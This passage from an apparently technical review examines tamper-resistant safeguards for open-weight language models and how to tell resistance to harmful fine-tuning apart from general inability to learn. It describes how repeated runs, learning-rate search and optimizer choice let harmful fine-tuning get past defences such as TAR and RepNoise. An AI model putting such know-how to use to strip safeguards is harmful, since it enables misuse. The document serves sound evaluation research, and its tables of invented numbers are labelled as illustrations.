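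As a benign test, they also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same settings as their harmful runs: a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a batch size of 16, and a mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning. The filtered models' scores on hazardous questions did not change. Circuit breaking, a defence that reroutes the model's internal activity on harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same training.

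This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the filter's effect intact, and the learning rate was sensible, at twice the floor. But the published finding concerns hazardous questions. A company adapting the filtered model to its own documents would need to know how fast the model's loss on WikiText fell compared with the unfiltered model's, at more than one learning rate.

### Best rates, optimizers and warm-up

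For each model and fine-tuning seed, Glarou and Jaggi searched a list of learning rates and kept the one that reached the target loss in the fewest steps. For every model, the next lower and next higher rates on the list were slower or never reached the target.

That check matters because, when the best tested rate is at the edge of the range, a rate outside the range may be better. In the sweep by Rosati and colleagues, the undefended model was fastest at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the highest rate they tried, so it might have learned faster still at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. TAR needed 66 steps at both $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, which suggests that its best rate was near those rates. If so, comparing each model at its best tested rate would understate TAR's slowdown.

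The defended model and its baseline can also have different best learning rates. When Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models of 113 and 224 million parameters with AdamW, the filtered baseline learned medical text fastest at $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and the model with suppression at $10^{-3}$. A user can correct a shift this small, but an evaluator who used $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for both models would underestimate how fast the defended model can learn relative to the baseline.

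The optimizer can matter as much as the learning rate. The larger models in the same study were pretrained with Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW rescales each weight separately. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model with the optimizer used in its pretraining because a mismatch weakens fine-tuning, and they found that AdamW was slower on their Muon models. Most people fine-tune with AdamW by default. If a developer releases a defended model pretrained with Muon, its users may find it slow to fine-tune and blame the defence, even though an undefended model with the same pretraining would have been slow too.

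Learning rates do not carry over between optimizers. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model that had received ELM but not SpecDef. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, AdamW reached 60% in about 26 steps, but Muon had reached only 29% after 765. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, Muon reached 60% in about 316 steps. A sweep designed for AdamW could miss most of the range in which Muon works.

Warm-up, which means starting with a very low learning rate and raising it over the first steps, can also change the result. Among the schedules that Glarou and Jaggi tried, a three-step warm-up was fastest with AdamW, and no warm-up was fastest with Muon.

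A few steps of warm-up can matter because their runs were very short. Each step used 40,960 tokens. At about one billion parameters, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one after two or three steps, and the model with suppression did so after about 51, which is the roughly twentyfold difference they report. If progress depends only on the sum of the learning rates so far, and an evaluator adds a ten-step linear warm-up to both runs, the filtered model would need about 7 steps and the suppressed one about 56. The slowdown factor would drop from 20 to 8 although neither model had changed. The assumption is crude, but any fixed delay takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one.

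The researchers also clipped gradients, shrinking any gradient whose length exceeded 0.5. Clipping should help against sudden jumps in the loss, but they used it throughout, so their results don't show how much it helped.

### Seeds that fail and losses that spike

The average number of steps can hide failed runs. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, GradDiff averaged 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures are consistent with two runs that took about 80 steps and one that hit the 510-step limit, in which case no run took close to 223 steps. The average would have been higher if the failed run had continued past the limit. Someone who fine-tunes a model once would probably prefer to know that one run in three failed.

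TAR's results at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ vary less, but its slowdown factor still ranged from about 4 to about 9. Its average of 66 steps with a standard deviation of 25 fits runs of 40, 70 and 90 steps, and the undefended model took 10 steps with every seed.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (presented at ICLR 2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of variation by rerunning published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the developers' released models. RepNoise's original code presented the training examples in a fixed order and had no other randomness, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each test with five seeds.

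Repeated runs of both defences gave a wide range of results, which included the published ones. At two of RepNoise's three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, some runs ended with accuracy near chance on the hazardous questions, while others with the same settings ended above 60%. Replacing the developers' training program with a widely used one also changed the results, even with the same data and learning rate.

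The researchers looked for worst cases because an attacker can keep trying until a run succeeds. If benign runs on a defended model vary as much as these did, an ordinary user with the budget for one run could easily get a bad one, and a developer who publishes a single benign score may have happened to get a good one. Fine-tuning on a permitted task with five seeds would show whether benign runs vary that much.

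Qi and colleagues also traced some of TAR's resistance to the start of training. In the first few steps, the loss spiked and the gradients were exceptionally large. They suspect that these gradients caused updates big enough to damage the model. Learning-rate schedules that began more gently made training steadier and largely removed the spike.

Those runs used hazardous text. If ordinary text also produces very large gradients in a TAR model, an honest user with default settings would see the loss jump at once and might abandon the run. The economics test by TAR's developers probably would not have shown this, because its low learning rate kept the first updates small.

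Loss spikes can also occur in undefended models. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes sudden, permanent jumps in the loss while training chemistry models on a large dataset, with several orderings of the data. A much lower learning rate prevented the jumps, but training converged more slowly and ended at a higher loss. Stronger weight decay, which continually pulls the weights towards zero, only delayed them. The jumps happened earlier with smaller batches and did not happen in models with fewer than ten layers. This was pretraining, where runs are far longer than in fine-tuning, so the causes may differ. Still, a user who cuts the learning rate in response to a spike during fine-tuning may also see slower convergence and a higher final loss.

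Runs can also diverge without the defence under test. When Rosati and colleagues trained their ELM model with Sophia, an optimizer that estimates curvature, at least one of the three runs at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ diverged before they applied SpecDef. One diverged run on a defended model is therefore weak evidence against the defence unless the baseline trains reliably with the same seeds and settings.

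*A Few Steps Further* (2026) measured general capability and harmfulness at 21 checkpoints in each of 72 fine-tuning runs on defended models, using several peak learning rates. At the highest rate, capability rose in some models and fell in others. Llama-2 with Vaccine improved from 0.451 to 0.537 on the capability measure. Zephyr with CTRAP fell from 0.574 to 0.501, as one would expect from a defence that ties harmful learning to collapse, and Qwen3 with VAA fell much further, from 0.455 to 0.255. The training data were harmful, which can also reduce an undefended model's capability, so these figures alone don't show how much of each fall came from the defence.

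### How little there is on permitted tasks

None of these sweeps used a harmless task. Few studies seem to have compared a defended language model with its baseline across learning rates on harmless data, or to have published loss curves or counts of failed runs for benign fine-tuning. It is therefore largely unknown which learning rates let a defended model learn a task such as school mathematics, even for TAR and RepNoise, which other researchers have examined closely.

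Glarou and Jaggi come closest in one respect, because their medical text is harmless and they tuned the learning rate for every model. But medicine was the subject they had suppressed, and they ran no separate fine-tuning on a permitted subject. To measure how medical fine-tuning affected other subjects, they fine-tuned models of 521 million parameters on medical text until each matched the unfiltered model's medical loss, then tested them on general and biology questions. Loss on general questions rose by 0.43 for the suppressed model and 0.09 for the filtered one, and loss on biology questions rose by 0.38 and 0.24 respectively. The suppressed model needed 13 times as much training to get there, which may explain most of the difference. But a user would still have to do the extra training and accept whatever the model forgets during it.

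Qi and colleagues tested TAR's biosecurity models before any fine-tuning, which gives direct evidence of where training on a permitted task would start. They used a wider set of benchmarks than the developers had. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Llama model scored 74.4%, the August 2024 TAR model 1.5% and TAR-Bio-v2 4.8%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the scores were 54.7%, 4.0% and 21.1%. The TAR models often wrote nonsense. General MMLU had fallen only from 65.7% to about 55%, probably because a multiple-choice exam requires the model to rank four options, not to write sentences.

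The newer model was also worse at answering harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. The researchers measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. The original model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, the August model's 5.0 and TAR-Bio-v2's 16.4. Correcting TAR's harmless training data by removing biology text seems to have made the safeguard more consistent but the answers to ordinary biology questions worse.

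Fine-tuning TAR-Bio-v2 on school mathematics would start from a model that can barely write a solution. Its score might rise very quickly as it regains the ability to write coherent answers. If the score climbed from 5% to 60%, the model would appear to learn very well in a before-and-after test, but it would still score 14 points below the original model without any fine-tuning.

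## How to measure fine-tunability without mistaking weak learning for resistance

If a defended model still gives few harmful answers after an evaluator fine-tunes it on harmful data, the defence may have blocked harmful learning in particular, or it may have made the model bad at learning anything. The harmful score can be the same in both cases, so the evaluator also has to fine-tune the model on a permitted task and compare its performance with that of the undefended baseline.

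Differences in ability can also be mistaken for resistance. Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a test in which a second language model judges whether an answer refuses the request and how specific and convincing it is. After malicious fine-tuning, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the eight-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time), but the small model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Hossain and colleagues attribute its lower score to lower capability, not stronger safety.

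Measuring refusals separately from answer quality also helps with defended models. The published TAR model refused 38% of the time after malicious fine-tuning, compared with 10% for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so at least some of its resistance seems to come from a safeguard that survived. But the refusal rate doesn't measure whether the model could learn economics.

### When collapse counts as success

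CTRAP and SEAM (*Self-Destructive Language Model*, 2025) are designed to make harmful training break the model, which Yi and colleagues call "conditional model collapse." Nonsense output therefore counts as a success after harmful training but as a failure after benign training, such as on customer emails, even though the outputs may look identical.

The collapse can also be partial. CTRAP's trap degrades the model's language ability gradually, so a permitted task that triggers it weakly might improve the model's accuracy on that task while making it slightly worse at everything else. Task accuracy would not reveal this loss. An evaluator should therefore also measure how much general ability the model loses during benign fine-tuning, and subtract the loss that the same fine-tuning causes in an undefended baseline.

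### A ratio of condition numbers

Zheng and colleagues propose a measure that does compare a harmful task with a permitted one. Their relative immunization ratio (RIR) is

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\kappa(H_H(\theta_I)) \,/\, \kappa(H_H(I))}{\kappa(H_P(\theta_I)) \,/\, \kappa(H_P(I))}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the condition number, $H_H$ and $H_P$ are the Hessians for the harmful task and the pretraining task, $\theta_I$ is the immunized feature extractor, and $I$ is the raw inputs with no extractor. The numerator is the factor by which immunization worsens the conditioning of the harmful task, and the denominator is the same factor for the pretraining task. An RIR far above 1 means the harmful task became much harder relative to the pretraining task.

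For deep networks, they replace the raw inputs with the original network before immunization, which is a better comparison for users.

The published results show why the two factors need to appear beside the ratio. The first experiment used house-price data, with predicting lot size as the pretraining task and predicting sale price as the stand-in for a harmful task. In the second, the researchers immunized an image-recognition network pretrained on ImageNet, with recognizing the country shown in a photograph as the harmful stand-in.

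| Data and method | Harmful task's factor | Pretraining task's factor | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, only the term that worsens the harmful task | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.24 |
| House prices, direct optimization of the two condition numbers | 1.5 | 0.016 | 93 |
| House prices, full method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 |
| Country photographs (ResNet18), only the term that worsens the harmful task | 20.7 | 20.7 | 1.04 |

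The first method made the harmful task's condition number 90 times larger, so it would win easily on the harmful factor alone. But it also made the permitted task's condition number 72 times larger, so most of the effect was to make learning harder whatever the task. The second method's ratio of 93 comes almost entirely from making the permitted task easier, and the harmful task's condition number rose by only half. Zheng and colleagues report both factors, so readers can see either problem.

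RIR does not measure how well a model learns a new permitted task, because it is calculated from condition numbers rather than training steps and uses the pretraining task as the permitted task.

The definition in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, since it includes a requirement much like trainability. But the measure the paper reports, the similarity gap ratio, is the percentage by which the immunized model falls short of the original after both have trained on the harmful task. The same formula would work for a permitted task, where a good result would be close to zero.

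### TamperTest follows the whole run

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, a paper for a workshop at ICLR, object to tests that look at a model only before and after an attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. They therefore test the model every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning and combine two scores at each point:

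$$\text{TRS}(t) = \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t), \qquad \text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\, dt$$

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under the curve of safety times capability. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so the researchers presumably divide the area by the number of steps.

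TRI multiplies the safety and capability scores so that a model cannot make up for lost ability with extra safety. The TAR model, for example, averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability, and it ranked last of the eleven models with a TRI of 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text). Averaging the two scores would have given it about 0.53.

The safety score is suspiciously high, though. Random guessing on four-option questions would get 75% of them wrong, but the TAR model got almost 92% wrong. It probably often failed to give a valid answer, which the test counts as safe. Guessing on every question would score about 0.75 on safety and 0.25 on capability, for a TRI of about 0.19. That is higher than TAR's TRI and about the same as Llama 3.2 1B Instruct's, so low TRI values need careful interpretation.

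TRI does not measure trainability either. If nobody could change a model's weights, and it got 72% of the hazardous questions wrong and 65% of the general questions right, both scores would stay constant for all 500 steps. Its TRI would be 0.47, higher than the best in the published ranking (0.358), yet nobody could fine-tune it. One of the four attacks starts with harmless training before switching to hazardous text, but the researchers don't measure what the model learns from the harmless part.

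The comparison between defences is also less reliable than it appears. The defended models are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the undefended baseline is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The defence latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and the baseline 0.316, but changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the baseline's score by 0.022, over four times that gap. Every run also used the same learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

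### TamperBench searches for the worst case

TamperBench (Hossain et al., KDD 2026) covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. It includes 40 trials for almost every pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, and a search program chose the settings for each trial. The learning rate ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and the training length from 16 to 1,024 steps.

They then discarded every trial that cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its starting value, and reported the most harmful model that remained. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. The limit matters because some trials leave a model that agrees to harmful requests but can no longer do much. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

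This is a much stronger test of resistance than a single recipe, but for permitted tasks TamperBench measures only retained ability. Two of the nine kinds of tampering are harmless fine-tuning on 1,350 passages from a collection of books, one with LoRA and one that updates all the weights. TamperBench scores the resulting model on harmfulness and MMLU-Pro, not on how well it learned to predict the text of books. The search also looks for the trial that makes the model most harmful, which may not be the one in which it learned most from the books. As with TRI, a model that could not learn at all would do very well.

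The 10% limit can also hide damage from benign fine-tuning. If an honest user's settings ruin a defended model, the trial exceeds the limit and is left out of the results. Reporting the number of discarded trials would show how many ordinary settings ruin each model. Recording the loss on unseen book passages in every trial would measure learning directly with almost no extra work.

MMLU-Pro scores are a reasonable proxy for some other abilities. When they fell by at least 10% after tampering, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But MMLU-Pro did not track LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. A stable MMLU-Pro score is therefore weak evidence about how well a model with a biosecurity defence performs in permitted biology, the permitted subject most at risk.

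A model might also fail tests of retained ability but still learn a permitted task normally. Hossain and colleagues applied T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, to two Llama models, and their MMLU-Pro scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.08. The treated model often copied an example from the prompt instead of answering. The researchers note that T-Vaccine's developers had measured benign ability after fine-tuning, so they may not have designed treated models to work well before fine-tuning.

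### The problem of a low start

Before any tampering, the published TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In 22% of its responses, the TAR model did not give an answer letter, often writing out the text of an option instead. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the gap to these formatting failures, but their regrading with a language model raised the score only to 24%, a gain of 6 points. The remaining 19 to 21 points of the gap came from wrong answers.

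Suppose a user fine-tunes both models on an invented set of science questions, on which they also start at 18% and 45%. After 200 steps, the TAR model scores 48% and the undefended model scores 60%.

- The TAR model gained 30 points and the undefended model 15, so by gain the defended model learned twice as much. It still finished 12 points behind.
- To reach a target of 50%, the undefended model had to gain only 5 points and the TAR model needed 32. Steps to target would make the TAR model look slow, even if it learns new material at a normal speed once it has recovered.

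The gain from fine-tuning overstates how well the defended model learns, as it would for TAR-Bio-v2 on school mathematics, because some of the gain is recovery of ability that the defence damaged. Steps to target understates how well the model learns, because it counts the time spent on that recovery as slow learning. Users have to wait for the recovery either way, so steps to target is the better measure of how much the defence slows them down.

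An evaluator can separate repair from learning by adding a control. They fine-tune the defended model on harmless questions in the same format but on an unrelated subject, then give it the science test. Suppose science training raised the model's score from 18% to 48%, and the control raises it to 40%. Then probably 22 of the 30 points were repair, and only 8 came from the science content.

A low starting score also distorts the 10% limit, which allows the undefended model to fall by 4.5 points but TAR by only 1.8. With 560 questions, TAR's score of 18% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a trial on TAR could pass or fail the limit largely by chance.

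### A protocol

The existing measures leave a gap that a fairly ordinary experiment could fill.

The experiment starts with a matched control, the same model with the same ordinary training but without the defence. When Hossain and colleagues applied CTRL, a defence in which developers rewrite the training data, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from about 0.4 to 0.08. A model trained on the same mixture of data without the rewriting scored 0.03. Most of the damage came from the ordinary training, but comparing CTRL only with the released model would have led evaluators to blame the defence. As with BECON, evaluators should ideally report both the released model and one with ordinary safety training as controls.

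Each model also needs its own learning-rate search on each task, because a shared rate can suit one model and not the other. Zheng and colleagues addressed this problem in their linear experiments by using the best possible step size for each model at every step. This is impractical for language models, but a grid search is feasible. Thirteen rates, four for each factor of ten, cover TamperBench's range from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$. With three random seeds per rate, this takes 39 short runs, about as many as TamperBench's 40 trials. Testing two models on two tasks, one harmful and one permitted, takes 156 runs in total.

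A grid also shows at how many learning rates the model reaches the target, which is a simple measure of how forgiving it is. If the control succeeds at seven of the 13 rates and the defended model at two, an honest user will struggle to find a rate that works, even if both models learn equally fast at their best rates. Evaluators should ignore rates too low for the control to reach the target. One such rate made slow learning in the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model hard to interpret.

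The best score among 39 runs is partly due to luck, so the evaluator should train again at the chosen learning rate with new seeds and report those results. Results at a common default, such as $2 \times 10^{-5}$, are also worth reporting because few users will run a search.

The tamper-resistant model and the control must have the same number of search runs, the same maximum number of steps and the same amount of text per step. The maximum number of steps should be many times what the control needs to reach the target. If the control needs 25 steps, a limit of 500 lets evaluators measure slowdowns of up to 20 times. They should record a run that hits the limit without reaching the target as "more than 20", and not average it as if it had reached the target at step 500.

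The permitted tasks should be ones that the control has to learn. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends tasks on which language models do badly without training and improve greatly with it, such as turning text into structured data. This excludes tasks on which models already score near the maximum, such as SST2. With 1,000 test questions and scores near 50%, two equally good models can differ by four points by chance, so a real loss can be detected on a task where the control gains 30 points but not on one where it gains 3. At least one task should be far from the restricted subject and at least one close to it, such as ordinary cell biology for a biosecurity defence.

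Evaluators should publish the whole learning curve for both benign and harmful runs. The target should be high, such as 90% of the control's improvement. If the control rises from 20% to 80%, the target is 74%. With a lower target of 50%, evaluators could miss that a defended model learns quickly at first but gets stuck at 65%. For the same reason, they should report final accuracy at the step limit alongside the number of steps needed to reach the target.

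Results tables should list failed seeds in a separate column. A model that fails one run in three has about a 13% chance of completing five runs without a failure, so even five clean runs are modest evidence of stability.

Evaluators should pair every benign result with a harmful one, using the same models, fine-tuning method, batch size and step limit. They should search for the harmful run's learning rate separately, because Li and colleagues found that immunization protected much less when the learning rate differed from the one the developers had planned for. Testing a single rate could therefore overstate how much the defence slows harmful training. Existing proxy questions are enough for the harmful run, so evaluators don't have to develop new attacks. After the benign run, they should also check that the safeguard still works, as TamperBench does.

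### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An evaluator applies the protocol to a defended model. The undefended control reaches the harmful threshold in 30 steps and the defended model takes 300, a slowdown factor of 10. On a permitted task, the control reaches the target in 25 steps and the defended model takes 200, a slowdown factor of 8.

Dividing the two gives a selectivity ratio:

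$$\frac{300/30}{200/25} = \frac{10}{8} = 1.25$$

This measure has the same form as RIR but uses measured steps instead of condition numbers. If the harmful task had slowed only as much as the permitted one, it would have taken 240 steps. Slower learning in general therefore accounts for 210 of the 270 extra steps, and only 60 are specific to harmful data. Someone who saw only the harmful result would call this a tenfold defence, even though most of the slowdown also appears on the permitted task.

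The table compares it with three other invented defences. Each entry for steps gives the control first and the defended model second.

| Defence | Harmful steps | Benign steps | Harmful slowdown | Benign slowdown | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff | 30, 300 | 25, 200 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Selective | 30, 300 | 25, 30 | 10 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Weak | 30, 33 | 25, 5 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Strong and costly | 30, 30,000 | 25, 2,500 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

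The stiff and selective defences are equally resistant and differ only in the benign runs, where an honest user needs five extra steps with the selective model and 175 with the stiff one.

But the ratio can mislead unless both slowdown factors appear with it. The weak defence scores 5.5 because the treatment happened to speed up the permitted task, while harmful training takes only three more steps than before. The house-price experiment with an RIR of 93 shows the same pattern. The defence with the highest ratio in the table is strong, but its honest users need a hundred times as much training.

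The ratio is also sensitive to small errors when the control learns quickly. If the evaluator had tested the models only every five steps, a recorded 30 steps could mean anything from 26 to 30, and a recorded 25 anything from 21 to 25. The stiff defence's true ratio could then be anywhere from 1.04 to 1.43. Testing after every step early in training removes most of this uncertainty, as does choosing a harder task that takes the control longer to learn.

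The ratio is less informative when a run never reaches the target. If the defended model does not reach the target on the permitted task within 500 steps, its benign slowdown is more than 20. With a tenfold harmful slowdown, the ratio of harmful to benign slowdown is then below 0.5, so the defence hurts permitted learning more than harmful learning. If the model misses the target on both tasks, the evaluator cannot calculate a ratio. The evaluator can conclude only that the model resisted both kinds of training and that the test found no sign of selectivity.

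The ratio also depends on the permitted task. A defence might have a ratio of 8 on news topics and 1.1 on cell biology, and the average would be far from the ratio for either group of users.

### When a developer accepts the loss

A developer could still release the model after seeing the result for the stiff defence. Trainability is an optional condition in the 2024 framework, and the attacker needs 300 steps whether or not honest users need a similar number. If the capability is dangerous enough, such as serious help with a biological weapon, a developer may reasonably accept slower fine-tuning for everyone.

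A model that resists all training also resists training on harms that nobody anticipated. This is an advantage over a selective defence, which relies on the developer's examples of harmful data and may fail on kinds of harm those examples don't cover.

This argument is strongest when the slowdown is very large. A tenfold slowdown only raises 30 steps to 300, which an attacker can easily run, so the stiff defence in the example noticeably inconveniences ordinary users for little protection.

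The developer should report any slowdown in benign fine-tuning, whatever its size. "Resists harmful fine-tuning" is a misleading description of a model that resists all fine-tuning, and a company could spend weeks trying to adapt it before finding out. The documentation could instead say that the model is for inspection and use as released, and list the benign slowdown factor, the learning rates tested and the number of failed runs alongside the results for harmful fine-tuning.
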